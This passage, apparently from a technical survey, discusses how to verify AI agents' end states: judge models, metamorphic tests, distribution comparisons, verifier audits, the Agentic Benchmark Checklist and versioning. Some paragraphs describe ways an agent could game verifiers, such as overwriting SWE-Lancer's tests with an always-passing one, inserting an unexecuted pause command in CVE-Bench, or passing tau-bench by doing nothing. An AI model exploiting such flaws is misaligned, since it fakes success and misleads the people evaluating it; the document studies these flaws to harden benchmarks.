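Flynt, whose GroundEval uses no judge model, argues that a deterministic score changes only if the agent's behaviour changes. With a judge model, a lower score after an update could come from a change in either the agent or the judge. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) grades research reports by applying rules to individual cells of the results, so that people can check a disputed score. It does not use a judge that reads the whole report, because scores from such judges vary between models.

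Judges can also make elementary mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply where the reference answer was "N/A". In *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, a hard-coded verifier agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge agreed on only 95. But the judge often had only what was visible on the screen, while the verifier could read the application's state, so the gap reflects access to the state as much as the quality of the judging.

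But a deterministic rule can be wrong every time, as with "The early Polish state". *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* uses a judge for this reason and cites an earlier study in which people agreed with such judgements 98% of the time. Flynt avoids the problem by excluding style and subjective quality from GroundEval. That is reasonable for questions about records, but the wording is part of the outcome when the task is to write to a hotel.

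An evaluator can reduce the disagreement by asking the agent to also enter the arrival time in a separate field, which ordinary code can check. Some judging is still necessary because the email may omit the time or give a different one, and the hotel will read only the email. The judge can review only the runs that pass the exact checks, so it cannot overturn a failure. If 60% of runs pass and the judge is wrong about 3% of those, its errors affect at most 1.8% of all verdicts.

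## Comparing the end states of two runs in a metamorphic test

The checks described so far need someone to decide what a good final state looks like for each task. A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and compares the outcomes, so it needs only a rule for how the two final states should relate. Zheng and colleagues would call Ana's original request the source input, and a version that puts the budget first and writes "the twelfth of May" a follow-up input. The evaluator runs the agent on each input, saves both final states and checks whether they relate as the rule requires.

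Both runs must start from fresh copies of the same initial state. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) warns that repeated runs are no longer interchangeable if they share a database that earlier runs have modified. If the source run takes the last seat on F1, the follow-up run has to book F2, and the evaluator may blame the new wording for the difference.

### Outcomes that should stay the same and outcomes that should change

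Let s be the final state of the source run and s′ that of the follow-up run. Writing "the twelfth of May" shouldn't affect anything Ana cares about, so the test requires φ(s′) = φ(s), where φ is the state abstraction. This relation is called invariance.

If the change should affect the outcome, the evaluator has to transform the source outcome before comparing it. For example, if the follow-up request asks for the itinerary to be saved as rome.txt, the expected outcome is the source outcome with the file renamed. The test then requires φ(s′) = T(φ(s)), where T is the renaming. T should apply to φ(s) and not to the raw state, because otherwise booking numbers and timestamps would make the comparison fail again.

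Sometimes nobody can write down T. If the follow-up request is for 13 May, the right booking depends on that day's flights and fares, which the source outcome doesn't contain. The evaluator can still require a weaker relation, such as that the booking has the new date and the same passenger and fare type. Many of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected for language tasks require only that the output change, for instance after someone adds a "not" to the question. In Ana's case, lowering the budget below the fare of F1 should rule out F1. But a relation that requires only a difference is easy to satisfy, since a booking on F1 under the wrong name also differs from the source outcome.

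An agent that does nothing passes the invariance test. It also passes the test with rome.txt, because there is no file to rename. Two runs can always match because both made the same mistake, so an evaluator who has a verifier should still use it.

A violation shows that at least one run went wrong only if the evaluator's metamorphic relation is correct. When Cho and colleagues checked violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Evaluators can easily change the meaning of a request by accident when they reword it for an agent. Replacing "refundable" with "flexible" can change the request, because some flexible fares allow changes but not refunds. Replacing "12 May" with "tomorrow" preserves the meaning only if the environment's clock is set to 11 May.

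Evaluators can also change the environment instead of the request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the names and data formats that the agent's tools use. The same date may then appear in different formats in the two final states, so a canonicaliser has to convert both to one format before the comparison.

### ReliabilityBench

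Gupta's ReliabilityBench (January 2026) defines a metamorphic relation for agents as a pair (φ, ψ). φ is a change to the task description, not a state abstraction, and ψ is the expected relation between the final states.

The experiment used 20 tasks, five each from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two trials per setting. Gupta tested two agent designs, with and without artificial tool failures, at three levels of rewording. The light level swaps synonyms, reorders constraints and changes date formats. The medium level adds paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the request.

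Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.88% of the episodes with unchanged requests (155 of 160) and 88.12% at the medium level (141 of 160). GPT-4o fell from 95% to 88.75%. Both models were already old when the results appeared. There were also only 20 tasks, with eight episodes each, so two tasks that became impossible after rewording could explain all 14 of Gemini's additional failures.

These figures are ordinary pass rates, not counts of pairs that violated the relation. Gupta's definition also relies on the verifier. It says that ψ is usually the identity, which taken literally would mean that both runs must end in the same state. But the formula that follows is

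v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

where v is the verifier, S₀ the initial state, and S_f and S′_f the two final states. This is only the "same verdict" relation, under which all failures match, so an agent that fails every task never violates it. And since someone has to write a verifier for each task, the definition gives up the main advantage of metamorphic testing.

The relation also misses whatever the verifier doesn't check. In one sample task, the agent has to book Bob the cheaper of two flights from London to Paris, and the travel check looks only at the reservation on that flight. If only the reworded request leads the agent to book both flights, both runs still pass, even though Bob didn't ask for the second booking. Comparing the bookings in the two final states would reveal the extra one without anyone having to work out which flight is cheaper.

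### Why one pair of runs proves little

Comparing final states directly has a problem of its own, because agents vary even when the input stays the same. Suppose an agent books F1 for Ana in 70% of runs and F2 in 30%. Two independent runs disagree if one books F1 and the other F2, which can happen in two orders:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

A test that requires the same flight would therefore report a violation in 42% of pairs without any change to the input.

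Now suppose a new wording shifts the shares to 10% for F1 and 90% for F2. The probability that a source run and a follow-up run disagree is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

So a single violation is only about 1.6 times as likely with the shift as without it. A relation that compares only verdicts can't detect the shift, because both flights are acceptable and every run passes before and after the change, even though the agent's preference has reversed.

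Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) make the same point about text in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They recommend comparing the distributions of outputs because two outputs may differ through random sampling alone. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software tests for agents, where what matters is whether an agent passes with sufficient probability, not whether it passed once. Turning off sampling doesn't solve the problem because hardware and software details can still make identical prompts produce different outputs, as Zheng and colleagues note.

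### Comparing distributions over classes

The remedy is to run the agent several times on each input, sort the final states into equivalence classes and compare the shares. Let pᵢ be the share of class i with the original input and qᵢ its share with the changed input. Three disagreement rates follow:

| Pairs of runs | Probability of different classes | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Both with the original input | W_p = 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0.42 |
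| Both with the changed input | W_q = 1 − Σ qᵢ² | 0.18 |
| One with each input | B = 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ | 0.66 |

The disagreement among unchanged runs, W_p, is the natural baseline. In the example, changing the input raises disagreement by 0.66 − 0.42 = 0.24.

This baseline can fail if the evaluator uses it alone. When the agent originally splits its bookings evenly between the two flights, B is 0.5 whatever the new shares are, so the difference is always zero. The difference can even be negative. If a new wording makes the first agent book F1 every time, B is only 0.30, which is below the baseline of 0.42. Subtracting the average of both within-input rates avoids this:

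B − (W_p + W_q)/2 = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The right-hand side is zero only if every class has the same share on both sides. In the flight example it is 0.66 − 0.30 = 0.36.

With a limited number of runs, the observed shares will differ a little even if the change has no effect. Rauba and colleagues handle this with a permutation test. They pool the outputs from both inputs, randomly divide them into two equal groups many times, and count how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the observed one. Their baseline is the similarity of text embeddings among the original outputs. An evaluator of agents could replace the embeddings with a score of 1 for the same class and 0 for different classes, but if the original outputs were split evenly between classes, this score would hide any shift, as above. It is therefore better to apply the permutation test directly to the class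 shares.

The number of runs makes a large difference. The last column below gives the share of random divisions that are at least as uneven as the result.

| Runs per input | F1 with the original input | F1 with the changed input | Random divisions at least as uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 2% |

Two trials per setting, as in ReliabilityBench, are therefore too few to detect a shift on a single task, even if the agent switches flights completely. An evaluator can use fewer runs per task by combining many tasks and shuffling the runs within each one. Testing every task separately leads to false alarms, since about five in a hundred unaffected tasks will cross a 5% threshold by chance. The method of Rauba and colleagues corrects for this.

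The comparison also depends on how φ groups final states into classes. If φ keeps the booking number, every run is its own class, all three disagreement rates are 1, and the comparison can't detect any shift. If φ drops the flight, F1 and F2 fall into the same class, and the comparison again misses the shift. Different kinds of failure also need separate classes, because a new wording might replace wrong names with unrequested emails without changing the pass rate.

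### An unchanged prompt with a changed result

A case from public administration shows why the unchanged runs are necessary. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models folders of invented records and vague instructions such as "Do what you want." No reference state exists for such a request, so the researchers sorted the runs into five classes:

- the agent wrote no file and ran out of turns or time
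- it read at least five of the records and stopped without writing a file
- it wrote only boilerplate
- it wrote something checkable against the records, without errors
- it wrote something that contradicts the records.

They also measured how often an agent created something or set itself a task at any point in a run. In a scenario about a city's budget, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 53% of 15 runs. When the researchers repeated the same instruction with the same 15 random seeds, the rate was 100%. Two other wordings of the instruction gave rates of 80% and 100%, in ten runs each, but these are not good evidence that the model is sensitive to wording, since the rate rose just as much when the wording stayed the same.

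The jump from 8 to 15 runs out of 15 is hard to explain by chance. Only about 0.6% of random divisions would be that uneven, although one such jump among ten models is less surprising. Perhaps the provider changed how it ran the model. An evaluator should therefore alternate original and changed inputs over the same period instead of comparing new runs with a baseline from months earlier.

Each model's most frequent class was more stable than the rates. It stayed the same for nine of the ten models when the researchers repeated the instruction, though they had to replace one model with its successor. Llama's changed from writing no file to writing boilerplate. Most of the models were small or fairly old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

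### What studies of consistency measure

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors and on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. They ran each task five times and also tried five paraphrases. For one task, their measure of outcome consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that pass. The result is 1 if all runs get the same verdict and 0 if half of them pass. The researchers average it over all tasks. Consistency was low across the models, and sensitivity to paraphrases varied a good deal between them.

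The true consistency is probably even lower. An agent that passes each run with 50% probability should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. A three-to-two split scores 0.04, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and the expected score is 0.2.

The measure uses only verdicts, so an agent that alternates between F1 and F2 gets a perfect score of 1. This matters less for τ-bench, where all passing runs of a task must end with the same database, but two failed runs can still end in very different states. The robustness score has a similar limit because it is the accuracy with paraphrases divided by the accuracy without them, capped at 1. It stays at 1 if paraphrasing turns one task from a reliable pass into a reliable failure and another from a reliable failure into a reliable pass.

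A single success rate can hide how consistently an agent succeeds across repeated runs. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on deliberately underspecified tasks. When a constraint was ambiguous, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each succeeded at least once in three runs on 49.0% of tasks, but GPT-Sol succeeded all three times on 25.5% and GLM-5.3 on 31.3%.

Other research compares actions instead of verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Ambiguous requests lowered argument similarity to 0.52. Conditions with more stable tool sequences had more correct runs. Variation in arguments didn't predict failure, so Yagubyan calls that variation benign.

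That conclusion is too broad to use for choosing a relation between outcomes. Searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" and booking F2 instead of F1 both count as a different argument, but only the second affects Ana. The link between tool sequences and success also comes partly from the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if the agent had called the required tools.

None of these measures compares the classes of final states that an agent reaches. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes metamorphic testing as a useful foundation for testing agents that vary between runs, but reports that there is still no comprehensive framework for managing the variation.

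### When to require the same outcome

The right requirement depends on who would object to a difference. If Ana is happy with either flight, the test should require only that both final states are acceptable. Switching from F1 to F2 is then not a fault, however often it happens. The drawback is that the evaluator needs a verifier again. Variety is sometimes even desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time.

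The test should require both runs to end in the same class when people compare outcomes or depend on getting the same one again. In another of their examples, an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five identical requests and denies it in the other two. Customers in the same circumstances would reasonably object. An evaluator should first test such an agent by repeating the unchanged request. If 42% of pairs of those runs end in different classes, the agent fails the requirement even without rewording.

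In some tasks, either outcome is acceptable, but the choice shouldn't depend on the detail that the evaluator changed. For example, the compensation clause in τ²-bench allowed two readings, so an agent could justify paying a customer either $50 or nothing. Suppose the agent pays 70% of the customers who write without mistakes and 30% of those who misspell a few words. A verifier that accepts both readings would pass every run. Requiring the same outcome in each pair of runs would produce many violations even if neither message had spelling mistakes. Comparing the distributions of outcomes for the two groups would show that the agent treats them differently.

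## Measuring whether the relation accepts and rejects the right states

Any of the methods described so far can reject valid final states or accept invalid ones, and reading a verifier's code seldom shows how often. An evaluator can find out by running the verifier on final states whose correct verdict is already known. This requires a set of valid states to detect false rejections and a set of invalid states to detect false acceptances. To test a relation that compares two runs, the evaluator needs pairs of final states that people have labeled as the same outcome or different outcomes.

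### Collecting valid states

The reference state alone is a weak test, because the author wrote the verifier with it in mind. Final states from people who have never seen the reference solution are a better test. Working by hand from the request, these people often make choices that the author didn't think of.

Agents are a cheaper source, preferably several built on models from different developers, because runs from the same agent tend to be similar. A person has to label these runs, including the ones the verifier failed. If the evaluator keeps only runs the verifier passed, the valid set can't be used to detect false rejections.

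The evaluator can fill the remaining gaps by deliberately trying other ways to do the task. For Ana's task, the evaluator could book F2 in one run, reserve the seat before paying in another, and compare fares with a different tool in a third.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built test states for the official verifiers of several benchmarks. For τ²-bench, they made valid variants by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup, to the reference sequence of tool calls. The verifier rejected none of these variants across the 146 airline and banking tasks. This is weak evidence against false rejections, because the verifier mainly compares databases and a lookup leaves the database unchanged. A valid set for Ana made only of such variants would not include F2.

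The MCP-Atlas benchmark uses a language model to grade answers. This judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 of 500 tasks. On 25 tasks, it didn't give full credit even to the reference claims copied word for word, so the set of valid states should include the reference itself.

### Building invalid states

The simplest invalid state comes from an agent that does nothing. To seed a side effect, the evaluator adds an unrequested action to a correct sequence, such as an email to Ana's manager. To create a small corruption, the evaluator leaves out one step or changes one value slightly, such as from 12 May to 13 May. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting state a near-miss. They ran each altered sequence in a fresh copy of the environment. This is safer than editing a saved state by hand because the environment makes all the resulting changes itself.

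Testing with near-misses revealed many weak checks in τ²-bench. On 33 of the 146 tasks, the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing, yet it accepted at least one near-miss. On those tasks, it rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses. Some of the near-misses it accepted may have left out only a lookup, which a comparison of databases can't detect.

A corruption should also be consistent across the environment. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which builds long computer tasks out of shorter ones, examined 135 verifiers and found that 76 referred only to values computed during the run. Such a verifier can pass a run whose outputs are all wrong but agree with one another. For example, a check that trip.txt matches the booking catches a wrong date in one but not the same wrong date in both, so the test set needs a state with 13 May in both. To fix this, the paper replaces intermediate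 values from the run with known correct ones. This suits tasks with one right answer, but requiring flight F1 would make Ana's verifier reject F2 again.

The evaluator must also check that each corruption breaks the task. Zhang and colleagues created 133 altered states in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by cutting reference scripts short or damaging one output file. The official tests accepted 44 of them. On review, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the missing line had only printed a message. The other 10 were false acceptances, so without the review the count would have been more than four times as high.

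The same caution applies to their result for DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. On 36 of 106 tasks, the verifier gave full marks to the developers' own patch with one block of changes removed. Zhang and colleagues regard every such patch as incomplete, but some of the removed blocks may have been harmless. When they removed single lines instead, the patches for at least 18 of the 50 affected tasks lost only a comment or documentation.

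In the audits, official verifiers were more often too lenient than too strict. In one task from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the evaluator compares five totals and gives full marks even if every transaction belongs to "unknown customer". The audit method probably explains part of this imbalance, because a program can produce hundreds of near-misses, while creating a different but valid solution usually requires someone who understands the task.

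### The eight end states of Ana's task

Ana's eight end states form a small test set. States (a) to (e) are valid, provided the log file in (d) contains nothing private, and (f) to (h) are invalid. The table shows whether each of four specifications accepts or rejects them, with wrong results in bold. The canonical form here leaves out log files.

| End state | Exact hash | Canonical form, one reference | Predicate on the booking alone | Predicate with closed-world check |
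|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) reference state | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| (b) other booking number and timestamp | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| (c) other file order, extra newline | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| (d) leftover log file | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| (e) booking on F2 | **fail** | **fail** | pass | pass |
| (f) cancelled booking and €40 fee | fail | fail | **pass** | fail |
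| (g) email to the manager | fail | fail | **pass** | fail |
| (h) wrong name | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| False rejections | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| False acceptances | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The total number of errors is a poor way to choose between the two middle columns. The canonical comparison makes one error and the predicate makes two. But if most agents book F2 and hardly any send stray emails, the canonical comparison will give more wrong verdicts in practice.

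The last specification combines a predicate with a closed-world check and permits one log file by its exact path:

```
ALLOWED_LOG = "booking-tool.log"

verify(s0, s):
    D = changes from s0 to s    # match rows by key, files by path

    if D does not insert exactly one booking: return FAIL
    b = the inserted booking
    if b.passenger ≠ Ana or b.route ≠ Oslo–Rome: return FAIL
    if b.date ≠ 12 May or b.price > €300: return FAIL
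    if b is not refundable or b.status ≠ confirmed: return FAIL
    if trip.txt does not describe b: return FAIL

    required  = { insert b,
                  insert trip.txt,
                  charge b.price to Ana's card once,
                  take one free seat from b.flight }
    permitted = { insert ALLOWED_LOG }

    if required ⊆ D and D ⊆ required ∪ permitted: return PASS
    return FAIL
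```

No condition depends on the booking's number, its creation time or the order of the files, so (b) and (c) pass without a separate canonicaliser. State (f) fails because the run inserted two bookings, and (g) fails because neither list covers the email. If the mock airline also sends Ana a confirmation, the author has to add that message to the required changes.

### Deleting one check at a time

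Getting all eight verdicts right is weaker evidence than it seems, because the author wrote the specification with these states in mind. Zhang and colleagues test the test set more strictly by deleting one check from the verifier and seeing whether any state then gets the wrong verdict. If none does, no verdict in the test set depends on that check.

Ana's eight states do badly on this test because every booking in the set meets the conditions on route, date, price, fare type and status. Deleting those conditions would change none of the eight verdicts. The invalid set therefore needs at least a flight to Milan, a flight on 13 May, a €310 fare, a non-refundable fare and a reservation that was never confirmed.

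New states can also reveal faults in the specification. If an agent adds €15 of travel insurance to the booking and the total stays below €300, the run passes because no condition covers that field of the new row. The specification would also reject a correct booking if the agent compared fares with a second tool and left a log file under another name.

Besides deleting checks, Zhang and colleagues require the verifier to accept the reference, to accept some states and reject others, and to give the same verdict in three repeated runs. They also require a person to settle every unexpected verdict. Repeated runs matter most for model judges. The MCP-Atlas judge gave different verdicts on 72 of the 500 tasks when it graded the same answer twice at temperature zero.

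### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned advice of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on earlier reports of faults and on 17 widely used benchmarks. They then assessed ten of the benchmarks in detail. They distinguish outcome validity (a pass shows that the agent succeeded at the task) from task validity (an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested). Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

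Some of these flaws did not involve comparing states. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could score 100% without solving anything by replacing the tests with one that always passes. A test set for a verifier should therefore include a state in which the agent has tampered with the verifier's files.

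Three of the checklist's rules concern state matching, and three of the ten benchmarks use it. The third of these benchmarks is OSWorld, in which agents operate desktop software.

| Rule | τ-bench | WebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accepted states include every state that success can produce | Met | Met | Met |
| The comparison also covers parts of the environment unrelated to the task | Met | Not met | Not met |
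| The right state is complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to produce it | Not met | Met | Met |

The checklist's second rule is its version of a closed-world check. An agent in OSWorld could complete the task, do something harmful elsewhere on the computer, and still pass.

The scores in the first row look too high. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench the point because each task supposedly has a unique final database, but Cao later found seven airline tasks in its successor with more than one defensible outcome. The points for the other two benchmarks are based largely on their papers' descriptions. An assessor who relies on documentation can easily repeat a designer's mistaken belief that the list of accepted states is complete. Checking the list against a set of independently produced solutions would test that belief.

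Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. One attack makes a database pause for a few seconds if a guess about its contents is right. The verifier searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. This inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

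### Passing τ-bench by doing nothing

The third rule exists because in some tasks the right outcome is no change, such as when a user asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The idle agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. Because the idle agent does the same thing every time, it still passes 38% if the evaluator requires eight successes out of eight. These tasks are still useful because an agent that gives in and refunds the ticket fails.

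τ³-bench, the corrected version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, apparently still gives idle agents full marks on some tasks. Its announcement doesn't mention idle agents. Zhang and colleagues' audit probably used this version, because it covers the banking tasks, which were released with it. In the audit, the reference solution changes nothing in the database on 24 of the 50 airline tasks. On 23 of those, the verifier also requires no information in the agent's messages, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks on 46% of the airline tasks, more than Zhu and colleagues found in the original benchmark.

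Correcting the reference solutions may have made the problem larger. In one task from *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors*, the original solution sends a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The corrected solution only looks up the customer, because the customer wants to keep the flight and the correction uses the strict reading of the compensation clause. An agent that does nothing now passes this task, which it failed before the correction.

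The obvious fix is to check the agent's message as well. τ²-bench already has a component that uses a model to judge statements about the conversation, but its judgments don't count towards the result of any task, perhaps because the model would introduce errors of its own.

Until somebody makes that repair, a benchmark's maintainers can at least publish the idle agent's score next to the others. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* lists this as a separate item. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA got credit for it, because it reports the results of a plain search engine.

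### How many test states are enough

Suppose a verifier makes no errors on n valid test states. Its true false rejection rate, p, could still be above zero. If the states are independent, the chance of n right verdicts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n when n is large.

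| Test states without an error | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Sixty cases without an error are therefore still consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%. False rejections and false acceptances need separate bounds, so an evaluator who wants a 5% bound on each needs 60 valid and 60 invalid states. A single error in either set of 60 raises its bound to about 8%. For Ana's last specification, five valid and three invalid states would be consistent with a false rejection rate of up to 45% and a false acceptance rate of up to 63%, even if somebody had drawn the eight states at random.

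The assumption most likely to fail is that the states are independent. Five near-misses made from one reference solution may all pass or fail for the same reason. If 60 states come from 12 tasks, and a verifier tends to be right or wrong about a whole task, the effective sample size is closer to 12 and the bound is about 22%. *Task Success Is Not Enough* deals with this by treating its 47 templates, rather than its 201 tasks, as the independent units.

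The bound also applies only to states like those in the test set. Zhang and colleagues note that most of their candidates are constructed and that real attempts may be harder to judge, so they regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy verifier. Labelled runs from real agents give better estimates of error rates, though constructed states are better for finding faults.

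### What the errors do to a score

Let α be the false acceptance rate, β the false rejection rate and p now the agent's true success rate. The observed pass rate is

p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

If a verifier rejects 5% of valid final states and accepts 5% of invalid ones, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that succeeds 10% of the time scores 14%. The errors therefore make strong and weak agents look more alike. False rejections matter most for a strong agent, since most of its final states are valid.

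An evaluator who knows both rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

p = (observed rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

In a sample report for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the true rate as e + (1 − 2e) times the observed rate, where e is the share of wrong reference answers. This seems to correct in the wrong direction, because it is the first formula above with α = β = e and the observed rate in place of the true one. With their e of 11.65%, it turns an observed score of 80% into 73%, whereas solving for the true rate gives 89%. It is also doubtful that the two errors are equally common, because a wrong reference answer makes most correct queries fail, but a wrong query passes only if the agent made a matching mistake.

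### Reviewing, versioning and rescoring

A specification needs maintenance even if nobody edits it. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 OSWorld browser tasks they examined had broken because the live websites used in those tasks had changed. The broken tasks lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 percentage points.

Maintainers can find faults by looking for odd patterns in the results. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking easy tasks that every agent fails, which may be impossible, and cases where agents succeed only on the hard tasks, which may contain shortcuts. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in release 2.1, many after reports from users, and several tasks that no agent had solved before became solvable. The audits of SWE-bench also found that a task no model solves may have a faulty specification.

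Complaints can be wrong too, so a reviewer has to decide each time whether the verifier or the agent was at fault. The reviewer can then add the labelled run to the test sets. Once the author has changed the specification to handle that run, it is no longer independent evidence, so the evaluator should set aside some labelled runs for measuring error rates.

Any change to the specification can change scores, so a result should state which version produced it. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers with three parts, which tell users what to do with old results:

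| Part that changes | What changed | What to do with old runs |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0 to 4.0) | Tasks, prompts, tools, data or computing resources | Run the agents again |
| Second (4.0 to 4.1) | The verifier, for example because it was too strict | Grade the saved runs again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details that don't affect verdicts | Keep the old results |

Version 4.0 revised 19 tasks, removed eight others, and changed the time and memory available to agents, so results from earlier runs don't apply to it. If a language model does some of the grading, replacing that model belongs in the second row.

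Regrading old runs takes much less work than repeating them, but it works only if the evaluator saved everything the new specification checks. The evaluator should regrade all old runs, including those that passed.

When people still disagree about the right specification, the evaluator can report results under a strict relation and a lenient one. For Ana's task, the strict relation could be the canonical comparison with one reference, and the lenient one the predicate on the booking alone. Suppose 100 runs end as follows:

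| End state | Runs | Strict relation | Lenient relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) to (d) | 50 | pass | pass |
| (e) | 20 | fail | pass |
| (f) or (g) | 10 | fail | pass |
| (h) | 20 | fail | fail |

The score is 50% under the strict relation and 80% under the lenient one, and the true success rate of 70% lies between them. The true rate always falls in this range if the strict relation accepts only valid states and the lenient relation accepts every valid state. Each relation has to avoid only one kind of error, so the evaluator can check the strict one with the invalid test set and the lenient one with the valid test set. A person needs to review only the 30 runs on which the two relations disagree. If one agent's strict score is higher than another's lenient score, the first agent ranks higher however the disputed runs are settled.
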